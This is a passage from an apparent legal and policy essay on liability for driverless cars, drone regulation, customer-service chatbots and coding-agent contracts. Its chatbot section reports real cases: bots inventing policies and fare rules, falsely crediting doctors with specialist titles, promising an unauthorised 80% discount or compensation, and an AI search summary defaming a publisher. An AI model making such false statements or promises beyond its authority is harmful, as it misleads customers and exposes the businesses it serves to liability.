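Responsibility is therefore less clear for cars whose owners must supervise them than for a robotaxi fleet. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the jury's division of blame sets no precedent. An appeals ruling would carry more weight. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

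Under Britain's Act, the person in the driver's seat of a private car cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while an authorised system is driving, and the authorised company answers to the regulator. But a system that needs constant supervision cannot be authorised, so drivers like McGee would remain responsible. An earlier statute makes the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

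### Should manufacturers pay for everything?

In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed eliminating most disputes over fault. Ordinary law would apply until highly automated vehicles made up 25% of vehicles on the road. Congress would then create a fund, paid for by the manufacturers of the automated vehicles, to compensate anyone injured in their operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and in return they could not sue the manufacturer for those injuries. The proposal is modeled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of who was at fault.

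Abraham and Rabin argue that manufacturers are best placed to prevent these crashes, and that courts and agencies lack the expertise to judge one driving algorithm against another. Ellen Bublick reviewed the proposal for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. She thought it sensible but less novel than it sounded, since scholars had long suggested similar schemes for other products. She also doubted that it would end disputes about what caused a crash. Ice, bad road design or a failure in a traffic network can contribute, and someone would still have to decide when to attribute the crash to the vehicle.

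Ryan Calo objected in *Commuting to Mars* that nobody knew what form the technology would take. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and funded a demonstration in California in 1997. A liability scheme designed for those cars would have been little use for today's, which rely on their own sensors. Calo thought Abraham and Rabin were taking a similar risk by assuming private ownership. They left property damage out of the fund, for example, apparently because they expected owners to keep buying ordinary car insurance. Calo expected technology companies or cities to own fleets, and warned that a single federal scheme would stop states and courts from experimenting.

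So far Calo has been right about fleets, at least for cars that need no driver. That weakens the case for a federal fund now, because responsibility is already fairly clear where one company runs the service. It is less clear who the "manufacturer" would be. Jaguar built many of Waymo's cars, Waymo supplies the system that drives them, and Uber manages the fleet in Austin and Atlanta. California's 2012 statute addressed part of this by treating a company that installs self-driving technology in someone else's car as the manufacturer.

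## Drone rules: hobbyists and film crews first, deliveries later

California approved driverless cars in stages, but American drone law developed through exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the country's airspace, wrote its general rule for one person flying a small drone within sight. Anyone who wanted to fly another way had to apply for an exemption or a waiver, which lets one applicant depart from a named part of a rule on stated conditions. Most photographers have needed neither since 2016, but delivery companies still needed several in late 2026.

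### Advice for model-aircraft flyers

In June 1981 the FAA published a short circular asking people who flew model aircraft to stay below 400 feet and keep away from other aircraft, populated areas and places sensitive to noise. Compliance was voluntary. In 2007 the FAA said that the circular covered only hobbyists and that businesses needed its approval to fly, even if they made the same flight with the same aircraft.

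Raphael Pirker was paid to film the University of Virginia from the air in October 2011. The FAA alleged that he flew a small drone at heights between 10 and 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with cars in it, and straight at a person who had to dodge. It fined him $10,000 for operating an aircraft recklessly. In March 2014 an administrative law judge threw out the fine because the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class. The judge wrote that flight regulations might otherwise apply to someone who threw a paper plane.

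The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed that decision eight months later. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board explained that the statute counts anything built or used for flight as an aircraft, whether or not a person is on board. The original 1958 version expressly included machines not yet invented. The board added that the 1981 circular had never exempted hobbyists from the ban on reckless flying. Pirker later settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

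The Rochester judge of 1900 excused a steam carriage from a statute whose wording covered it, because legislators had been thinking of something else. The board instead followed the wording, and found that a definition more than fifty years old covered a drone without amendment. Its ruling is a counterexample to the idea that old rules fit new machines badly.

### Film sets and the first exemptions

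Congress had meanwhile written the distinction between hobby and business use into law. A 2012 statute barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft that people flew for recreation under a hobby organisation's safety guidelines, though the agency could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft. For everyone else, the statute let the FAA approve drone use case by case until a general rule was ready. The FAA had to consider each drone's size, weight and speed, and whether it would stay in the operator's sight.

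Film companies received the first of these exemptions in September 2014. Film sets were an easy case because producers control who is on set, and everyone below the drone has agreed to be there. The FAA's conditions included daylight, a 400-foot ceiling, an operator who could see the drone, and a pilot's licence for manned aircraft.

Farmers, estate agents and building inspectors soon filed petitions too. In 2015 the FAA began approving petitions in summary form when they resembled ones it had already granted, and by the time a general rule took effect it had granted more than 5,000. As a result, the FAA also applied conditions that suited film sets to flights over wheat fields and rooftops. These conditions did not all become permanent, since the general rule replaced the pilot's licence, the most expensive condition for many applicants, with a written test.

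### One pilot watching one small aircraft

That rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay below 400 feet and fly in daylight. The pilot had to be able to see it, could fly only one drone at a time, and could not fly it over people who were not involved in the flight.

These limits follow from how pilots avoid collisions. The pilot of a manned aircraft looks out of the window and steers away from other aircraft. A drone has nobody aboard, so someone on the ground has to keep watch. The height limit keeps drones below most manned aircraft, which generally have to stay at least 500 feet from people and buildings.

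The 400-foot figure has lasted since 1981, but its survival is poor evidence of lock-in. The reason for the limit still holds, and European regulators chose almost the same one, 120 metres. History may still have influenced the choice of number.

Pilots could ask the FAA to waive most of the limits. GAO's *Drones* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 17,098 requests between fiscal years 2019 and 2021. The FAA approved about 20% and denied about 63%. It said it denied most of those because applicants left out information. Nine of the 15 industry groups that GAO interviewed said the FAA had not made clear what it wanted. One FAA office told an applicant that it would get its waiver, and another office told the same applicant that it would not.

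Waivers helped change the rule. In 2021 the FAA let pilots fly at night and over people without a waiver if they met certain conditions. Officials said they had drawn on earlier waivers, but they could not show GAO which lessons they had used. Flights beyond the pilot's sight still needed case-by-case approval. The FAA approved 203 waivers for them in 2024, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, and by December 2025 the total had passed 1,000.

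### What a delivery company had to do

Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016. Part 107 did not allow that business in the United States, because Zipline's drones fly far out of sight and the FAA would not waive the line-of-sight limit for a company carrying other people's goods for pay. FAA officials confirmed to GAO that such a company could fly beyond line of sight only with an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter planes and small commuter airlines.

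An applicant had to pass the same five-phase review as an airline and request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for an aircraft with nobody on board, such as carrying flight manuals. Wing, another sister company of Google, got the first certificate in April 2019. UPS followed that September, Amazon in August 2020 and Zipline in June 2022. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests from drone companies and issued those four certificates.

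The wait averaged two and a half years at first and later fell to between six and eight months. McNabb (2025), in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, reports these figures from an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which counted six certificates by mid-2025. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight".)

Operators with permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight often had to have someone else keep watch. In an FAA trial programme called BEYOND, operators made more than 44,000 such flights, and only about 2% had no visual observer on the ground.

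Suppose a ten-mile route carries four deliveries an hour and needs one observer, paid $25 an hour, for every two miles. The five observers would cost $125 an hour, or about $31 per delivery, which is more than most customers would pay to have a sandwich delivered.

Zipline received permission to fly deliveries in the United States without observers in September 2023, fifteen months after it received its certificate and about seven years after it started in Rwanda. By April 2024 it had made over a million deliveries on four continents, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners.

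### Why hobbyists lost their protection

Congress wrote the 2012 protection for model aircraft with clubs in mind, whose members often built their own aircraft and flew them at a shared field. Within a few years, almost anyone could buy a cheap camera drone that was ready to fly. The FAA responded in December 2015 by ordering owners to register. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the order as it applied to model aircraft, because registration was a rule and the statute forbade any rule about them.

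Congress restored registration that December and repealed the protection in October 2018. The FAA wanted to be able to identify every drone in the air, which would hardly work if over a million recreational drones were exempt. Commercial operators, who would share low-altitude airspace with those drones, also pushed for repeal. The main hobby organisation, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, opposed repeal.

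The protection had lasted six years, while Section 230 has lasted thirty so far. Both were immunities that Congress wrote for an early group of users, and both had organised defenders. But the internet companies that relied on Section 230 grew into some of the largest in the world, while a newer industry and security agencies opposed the hobbyists. An early rule's survival may depend more on who comes to rely on it than on how early it was made. Hobbyists kept a narrower exception, which lets them fly without a pilot certificate if they fly for fun, keep the drone in sight, follow a recognised organisation's guidelines and pass a short safety test.

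With the protection gone, the FAA issued its remote identification rule in January 2021. Drones must broadcast their identity, location and altitude by radio, and the location of their control station or take-off point. Flyers at approved sites, typically club fields, are exempt. Tyler Brennan, who owned a shop for drone racers, argued in court that this amounted to tracking people without a warrant. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in July 2022. It reasoned that people who fly drones in the open air can't generally expect their location to stay private during the flight, but left open later challenges to particular uses of the data.

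Remote identification helps police find a careless pilot but does little to prevent collisions. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) describes research in which some beacons reached far enough to give the pilot of a manned aircraft time to turn away, while others met the FAA's standard but reached only a fraction as far. Ending the hobbyists' protection sooner would therefore have done little to make deliveries possible.

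### From the pilot to the company

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond sight, known as Part 108. The table compares it with Part 107.

| | Part 107 (2016) | Part 108 (as proposed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Within the pilot's sight | Beyond it |
| Maximum weight | Under 55 pounds | 1,320 pounds, including cargo |
| Maximum height | 400 feet | 400 feet |
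| Who must qualify | The individual pilot | The operating company |
| Who gives way | The drone, to all other aircraft | Usually the drone, but some aircraft that do not broadcast their position must yield to it |

The proposal drops the requirement of one pilot per drone. Law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), describes a "corporate responsibility model". The company would train its staff, keep records and be responsible for safety, much as a robotaxi company is for its fleet. There would be no individual pilot's certificate. Staff would give high-level commands to an automated system, such as sending a drone to an address, instead of steering.

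Some businesses that had adapted to the old system objected. DLA Piper (2025) reports complaints that the proposal would rule out manual control and gave companies with waivers no clear way to move to the new rules. The businesses wanted the FAA to recognise their safety records. Exceptions can create their own supporters, since a company that has spent years winning a waiver has reason to want it to keep its value.

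Private pilots were more concerned about the right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to all other aircraft. Part 108 would require a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A glider pilot might have to yield to a drone that is very hard to see.

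The FAA reopened comments on that part of the proposal in January 2026. The White House had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Congress had required the rule by 7 December. The day after that deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on. Until a final rule takes effect, companies need waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond the operator's sight.

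### Europe's three categories

The European Union's common drone rules, which took effect in December 2020, classify flights by risk, whether or not they are commercial. GAO describes three categories. Low-risk "open" flights need no authorisation if the operator stays within set limits, such as keeping the drone in sight. Medium-risk "specific" flights need approval from a national aviation authority after a risk assessment. The riskiest flights, called "certified", require certification and licensing, somewhat like ordinary aviation.

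In Europe, a hobbyist filming a beach and a photographer paid to film it follow the same rules if they fly the same drone in the same way. A delivery flight beyond the pilot's sight falls into the European "specific" or "certified" category because of its risk, whether or not anyone pays for it. In the United States, only the paid photographer needs a Part 107 certificate to film the beach.

European officials could see the American rules and how many people were buying camera drones, and they chose not to separate hobby from business flying. That suggests the model-aircraft clubs strongly influenced the American division. The Europeans did keep the line-of-sight requirement for routine flights, which suggests that this limit would have appeared whoever had flown first. But they could also have copied it from the American rules, so the comparison is inconclusive.

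### Early rules or unsolved collisions?

FAA officials told GAO in 2023 that a rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight would not be feasible until the industry had a standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. They said the equipment for this was still too large and heavy for small drones and used too much power.

Drone operators usually avoid manned aircraft by relying on ADS-B Out, a transmitter that many of those aircraft carry. It broadcasts the aircraft's position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone operator with a receiver can pick up the signal from a few miles away and change course. Most waivers for flying beyond the operator's sight depend on this method. But gliders and balloons often lack the electrical system to power a transmitter, and crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly low without one. Police and military crews may have permission to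 switch theirs off, and hills block the signal.

Other sensors can find aircraft that are not broadcasting, but GAO heard about problems with each of them. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, and microphones pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar works at night but has a short range and is hard to move. Extra equipment also makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something.

Some of the delay was administrative and had nothing to do with sensors. The FAA cut the wait for an air-carrier certificate by about three quarters without a new general rule, so much of the original wait was probably procedural. The agency was also slow to learn from the exceptions it granted. GAO found that the FAA's waiver database had no field for identifying the more complex flights. A committee advising on the rule for flights beyond sight never received the final report on an earlier trial programme,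 so it could not use the lessons. The FAA then published its proposed rule almost eleven months after Congress's deadline.

Comparing other countries helps somewhat to separate the causes. Zipline's early start in Rwanda shows that the aircraft worked and that a government could approve them, but Rwanda has far fewer small planes for a drone to hit. Canada, a closer match, began with a line-of-sight rule in 2019 and since November 2025 has allowed routine low-risk flights beyond sight, mainly away from people and busy airspace. Starting with line of sight did not prevent Canada from allowing these flights later, though the change took six years.

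On this evidence, the need to avoid collisions delayed American drone deliveries more than the choice to write rules for hobbyists and photographers first. If delivery companies had arrived before the film crews, the FAA would still have had to keep their drones away from crop dusters. The early rules had more effect on how the companies got approval. The companies had to apply under regulations meant for airlines, which probably delayed the first applicants by a year or two each.

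Another early rule, which let small aircraft fly without transmitters, may have hindered drone deliveries more. These aircraft flew that way for decades before anyone planned to deliver parcels by drone, and regulators have let many of them continue. AOPA notes that the FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out transmitters for all flights below 500 feet, but the agency proposed the change in right of way instead. Some private pilots don't want a transmitter because the authorities could use it to track them, and GAO found that the cheap portable versions the FAA had tested still lacked approval for general use. Collision avoidance is therefore partly a legal question of whether people who were flying first must carry equipment for the benefit of those who came later.

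## AI agents in customer service: who is bound by what they say

Companies could put chatbots on their websites without a permit or an exemption, because customer service had no equivalent of the FAA. Most of the rules have instead come from ordinary law, applied after something went wrong. In a typical dispute, a company's chatbot states a policy or makes a promise, a customer spends money because of it, and the company then says the chatbot was wrong and refuses to honour the answer.

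### A bereavement fare

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

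Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The case's most famous phrase, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", was tribunal member Christopher Rivers's own description of what this argument implied. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether a customer read something on a static page or in a chat.

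Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers had very little evidence about carelessness, because the airline told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and noted that it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another. Because Moffatt needed little proof beyond the wrong answer, the result is close to strict liability.

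The airline also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but never submitted the relevant part. The decision therefore leaves open whether a contract term could have protected it.

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost, including taxes and charges. Rivers made two C$10 errors in calculating them, both in the airline's favour. Moffatt's tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the cheaper outbound ticket would have cost C$464.23, not C$474.23, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

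Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the lawyer McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, and its decisions do not bind the courts.

### How a small refund became a precedent

The result surprised few specialists. Two University of Ottawa law professors had expected such a decision based on agency law, according to the university's *Air Canada chatbot court case*. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it perhaps the first decision to apply to chatbots the established principle that companies are responsible for computers they programmed in advance. A Hong Kong court had relied on a British Columbia decision, which had relied on a textbook by Sookman. Xenophon Huddy's treatise had helped to spread car law in much the same way.

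Air Canada's chatbot probably did not use generative AI. A spokesperson said the company had developed it before that technology became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The tribunal heard no evidence on the point. Commentators have nevertheless treated the case as one about language models that make things up. PYMNTS's trade-press article *Courts to Companies* describes the fare policy as fabricated in this way and treats the law as settled. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, more cautiously call the case a potential precedent for a duty of care.

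Legal academics were less enthusiastic. In the archived mailing-list thread *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases.

Much of the decision's influence has come from people who write about law, and they have applied it more broadly than a cautious judge might. That may do little harm where the underlying rule is old and sensible. The comparison with a static web page is more likely to cause trouble. It suits a program that answers questions from a fixed script, but some AI agents can also negotiate with customers or cancel bookings, which a static page cannot do.

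### Apparent authority

Lawyers can also use the doctrine of apparent authority to hold a company to its chatbot's promises. Under this doctrine, a business must honour a deal that someone made in its name if the business itself led the customer to reasonably believe that the person had the power to make it. For example, if a receptionist gives a guest a free night against the manager's instructions, the hotel may still have to honour it, because the hotel put the receptionist behind the desk and the guest could not know about the instructions.

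Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the doctrine already covers chatbots. A company gives its chatbot company branding and an official role, and customers can't see the chatbot's instructions. Hinojosa cites *Moffatt* in support, although Rivers did not decide the case on that ground.

The choice of doctrine can change the amount at stake. Hinojosa describes a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer bigger and bigger discounts, until it produced a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

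Suppose the goods had a list price of £8,000. If the chatbot had apparent authority, the owner would have to supply them for £1,600 and give up £6,400. Under negligent misrepresentation, the owner would owe only what the customer lost by relying on the chatbot, which might be nothing once the deposit was returned. The owner's best defence to the apparent authority claim is that nobody could reasonably think a small shop meant to give 80% off because a customer had haggled with its chatbot for an hour.

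The doctrine also fits software badly in other ways. The standard American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. A court could get around that by asking only what the company led the customer to believe, but it would find it harder to say what a reasonable customer should believe. People know roughly what a receptionist can decide, because receptionists in most hotels have similar powers. A chatbot built on a language model may discuss almost anything, so its offer of a discount is poor evidence that the company lets it give one. Unlike a chatbot, a receptionist who oversteps may also lose the job or have to compensate the customer personally, and so has a reason to say no.

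Hinojosa replies that the company is best placed to prevent these mistakes and should not be able to save money on staff by passing the risk to customers. This argument is persuasive when a chatbot misstates the company's own refund policy, but much less so for the 80% discount.

A court in China ruled that a chatbot's promise to a user did not bind its developer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal status and so cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised the application to speak for the company. The law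 firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed.

Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers inferred that the company was responsible for what its chatbot said, while the Hangzhou court inferred that the chatbot's promise bound no one. The difference is partly due to the facts, since Liang was using a general assistant to look up a university, whereas Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. A customer has much better reason to treat an answer like the one Moffatt got as the company's word.

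### Disputes that never reach a judge

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out, and some wrote to customer support. A bot named "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Users began cancelling their subscriptions, according to the Fortune article *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025).

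Cursor cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said customers could use several machines. The company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labelling AI replies to support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

The bot's mistake disadvantaged the customers, so they would have had nothing to enforce under apparent authority. A user who cancelled because of it could perhaps have claimed for misrepresentation, but the loss would have been a few weeks of a cheap subscription. An apology and a refund were better for everyone than a lawsuit, but they produced no ruling. If companies settle the clearest complaints this way, the disputes that reach a judge will tend to involve an unusually stubborn company or an unusually persistent customer, as in *Moffatt*.

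### Two German rulings

German courts have gone further, partly because people other than the customer can sue. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. After further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Both men are doctors but had not completed the specialist training.

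The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026, under the law on misleading commercial practices. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained nothing false about the doctors, and that the answers were therefore unforeseeable. The judges thought it obvious that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications, and they regarded the chatbot as a tool the clinic used to talk to patients. They compared it with a program for generating contracts, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated as its operator's conduct in 2021. They did not think it mattered that the contract program assembled text people had written, while a language model composes its own.

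After the complaint, the clinic had told the chatbot to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter to block the word for "specialist". The court used this repair as evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the answers earlier. American courts might not follow that part of the reasoning, because they generally exclude evidence of later repairs offered to prove negligence, to avoid discouraging repairs.

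The association won €260 for the cost of its warning letter and an order forbidding the false titles, backed by fines of up to €250,000. It did not have to find a patient who had relied on the answers or lost money. This solves the problem, clear in *Moffatt*, that hardly any single customer has enough at stake to sue. However, the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final that June.

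DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the Hamm ruling and *Moffatt* as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. But the German judges had a different statute and their own precedents, and they probably reached the same answer independently. If so, the fact that a Canadian airline case came first had little effect on the rule.

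The second ruling, which made news around the world in June 2026, concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January, a search for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a company it owned complained to Google in February, then asked the Regional Court of Munich for an injunction.

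On 28 May the court granted most of what the publishers wanted. In German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) held that this protection, which is narrower than the American immunity under Section 230, did not cover the summaries, because Google's system had put the answer in its own words and order and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also pointed out that applying the protection would leave a legal gap, since the publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false statements.

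Google argued that users could check the summary through its links, and that people know they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher can still be liable for a false statement that readers could have checked, citing cases about people who read only a newspaper's front page. The summary was a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court therefore rejected the defence that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, but it did not decide whether a prominent warning would have helped.

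Google planned to appeal, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google said the summaries are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The injunction is an interim order and awards no damages, but the principle could be expensive. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10% of summaries contained mistakes. They calculate that at five trillion Google searches a year, this rate would produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, and they accept that most errors are harmless.

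Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists two more German decisions, from Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025, that recognized the same kind of responsibility under different laws. The courts agree so far, but a single decision from the Federal Court of Justice could still end that agreement.

### Warnings, labels and the right to a person

A company might try to avoid this by printing a notice under the chat box that answers may be wrong and only the published terms count. None of these rulings settles whether that would work against a consumer. Air Canada never produced its terms, and Google's summary carried no warning. The Hamm judges rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought many people trust a computer more than a person, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to disbelieve it.

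Hinojosa thinks a standard disclaimer should not count, because the company presents the chatbot as an official source. A 1993 European consumer law directive offers some support. Its list of contract terms that courts may treat as unfair includes terms that limit a seller's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. The drafters had human salespeople in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot counts as an agent. American courts will have to decide a similar question, how far a 1999 statute on electronic contracts covers AI agents.

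Several laws require a company to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. Since 2019, California has banned misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks, and a company there cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by blaming generative AI for what it told a customer. In 2025, Maine passed a disclosure law for chatbots used in trade. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure from August 2026, unless it is obvious that the customer is talking to an AI system.

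These disclosure duties are meant to protect customers, but they may also help a company that misled them. Negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, and Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that one knows to be unreliable. The German rulings suggest otherwise, and a label saying "AI assistant" does not warn customers that its answers are false. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating that disclosure does not reduce liability.

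California's newer chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and excludes bots "used only for customer service". It covers companion chatbots, which offer something like friendship, and requires their operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's companion chatbot law has a similar exclusion for customer service.

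The exclusion makes sense for a bot that tracks parcels. But legislators wrote it for a familiar use, and companies can widen that use while still calling it customer service. That label would cover an insurer's claims bot that spends an hour with someone whose house has burned down, or a bank's bot that talks to a customer who has just lost everything to a fraudster. Because of the word "only", courts can treat a bot that also acts as a companion as outside the exclusion, but this does not help when the conversation stays on the claim.

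Laws that give customers a right to reach a person are less common than laws that require AI to be labeled. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from offering customers only automated help. An EU directive that applies from June 2026 gives people buying financial services online a right to human intervention if the seller uses tools such as chatbots. In July 2025, US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced a bill that would let callers ask for a human agent based in the United States.

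Customer service does not always set the pattern for other sectors. The European rule for financial services is stricter, and it was adopted while chatbots were still fairly new in finance. Speaking to a person also matters in these disputes. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by telephone on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate bereavement fare, but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming it after the flight.

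### What refund disputes leave undecided

A lawyer charging C$300 an hour would have used up Moffatt's award in less than three hours. Awards this small discourage appeals and expert evidence, so a tribunal can hold a company liable without learning how its chatbot works. Nobody has had to define reasonable care, such as how many test questions a company should ask before launch or how often it should read the transcripts. The German injunctions do not define it either, because the claimants in those cases did not have to prove fault.

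Small sums also keep the developer out of court. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer quoted in National Magazine, compares the situation to a staffing agency that sends a bad temp. The employer blames the agency for its choice, and the agency blames the employer's training. With a few hundred dollars at stake, the company that serves the customer has little reason to start that argument with the developer, and their contract may settle it privately. Meghan Bridges, another lawyer quoted there, says the big unanswered question is whether an AI company owes any duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract.

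The loss in *Moffatt* was purely financial, so a payment could remedy it. If a pharmacy's chatbot misstated a dose and a customer was hospitalised, refunding the medicine would not make up for the harm. A court would have to consider whether the dose caused the illness, what the pharmacist should have checked, and what the customer's doctor had said. The Hamm case involved a clinic, and the judges said that health care calls for especially strict standards, but the case concerned advertising, not treatment.

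Rivers based the airline's duty on its commercial relationship with Moffatt. That reasoning does not help someone who has never dealt with the company. The Munich publishers were in that position, but they relied on German law protecting a business's reputation, which is of little use to a person complaining about an injury or a lost payment.

All of these cases also concern something a chatbot said. But an AI agent in customer service can now close an account or send a refund to the wrong person without telling the customer anything. Negligent misrepresentation requires a statement that somebody relied on, and such actions may not involve one.

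## AI agents in coding: contracts, human review and technical standards

Coding agents mostly take actions rather than make promises, and their mistakes usually hurt the business using them. That business has already accepted the supplier's terms, which leave it little to sue for, so courts have had few chances to make rules for these agents. Most of the rules have come from suppliers' lawyers, from programmers, and from the engineers who write technical standards.

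### Who pays under the contracts

The published business terms of the large suppliers are very similar. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025, and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding assistant whose support bot invented a login policy. Cursor became Grok Build in late November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). An indemnity in these contracts is a promise to defend the customer against someone else's claim and pay what a court awards.

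| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must judge whether output is fit to use | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Promise about quality | None | Service will match its documentation | Service will largely match its documentation |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Lost data | Excluded as an indirect loss | Not named, but indirect losses are excluded | Excluded, whether direct or indirect |
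| Cap on what the supplier pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. The new version keeps the twelve-month cap, according to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms.

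The indemnities address an early worry about copyright in AI-written code. In November 2022 programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, claiming that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their work without following the licences. Business customers feared they would be sued too, and from September 2023 Microsoft and then other suppliers promised to cover them against copyright claims. Software companies had offered similar indemnities for decades, so the lawsuit probably sped up these promises more than it caused them. None of the three suppliers offers the same cover when an agent destroys records belonging to a customer's own customers.

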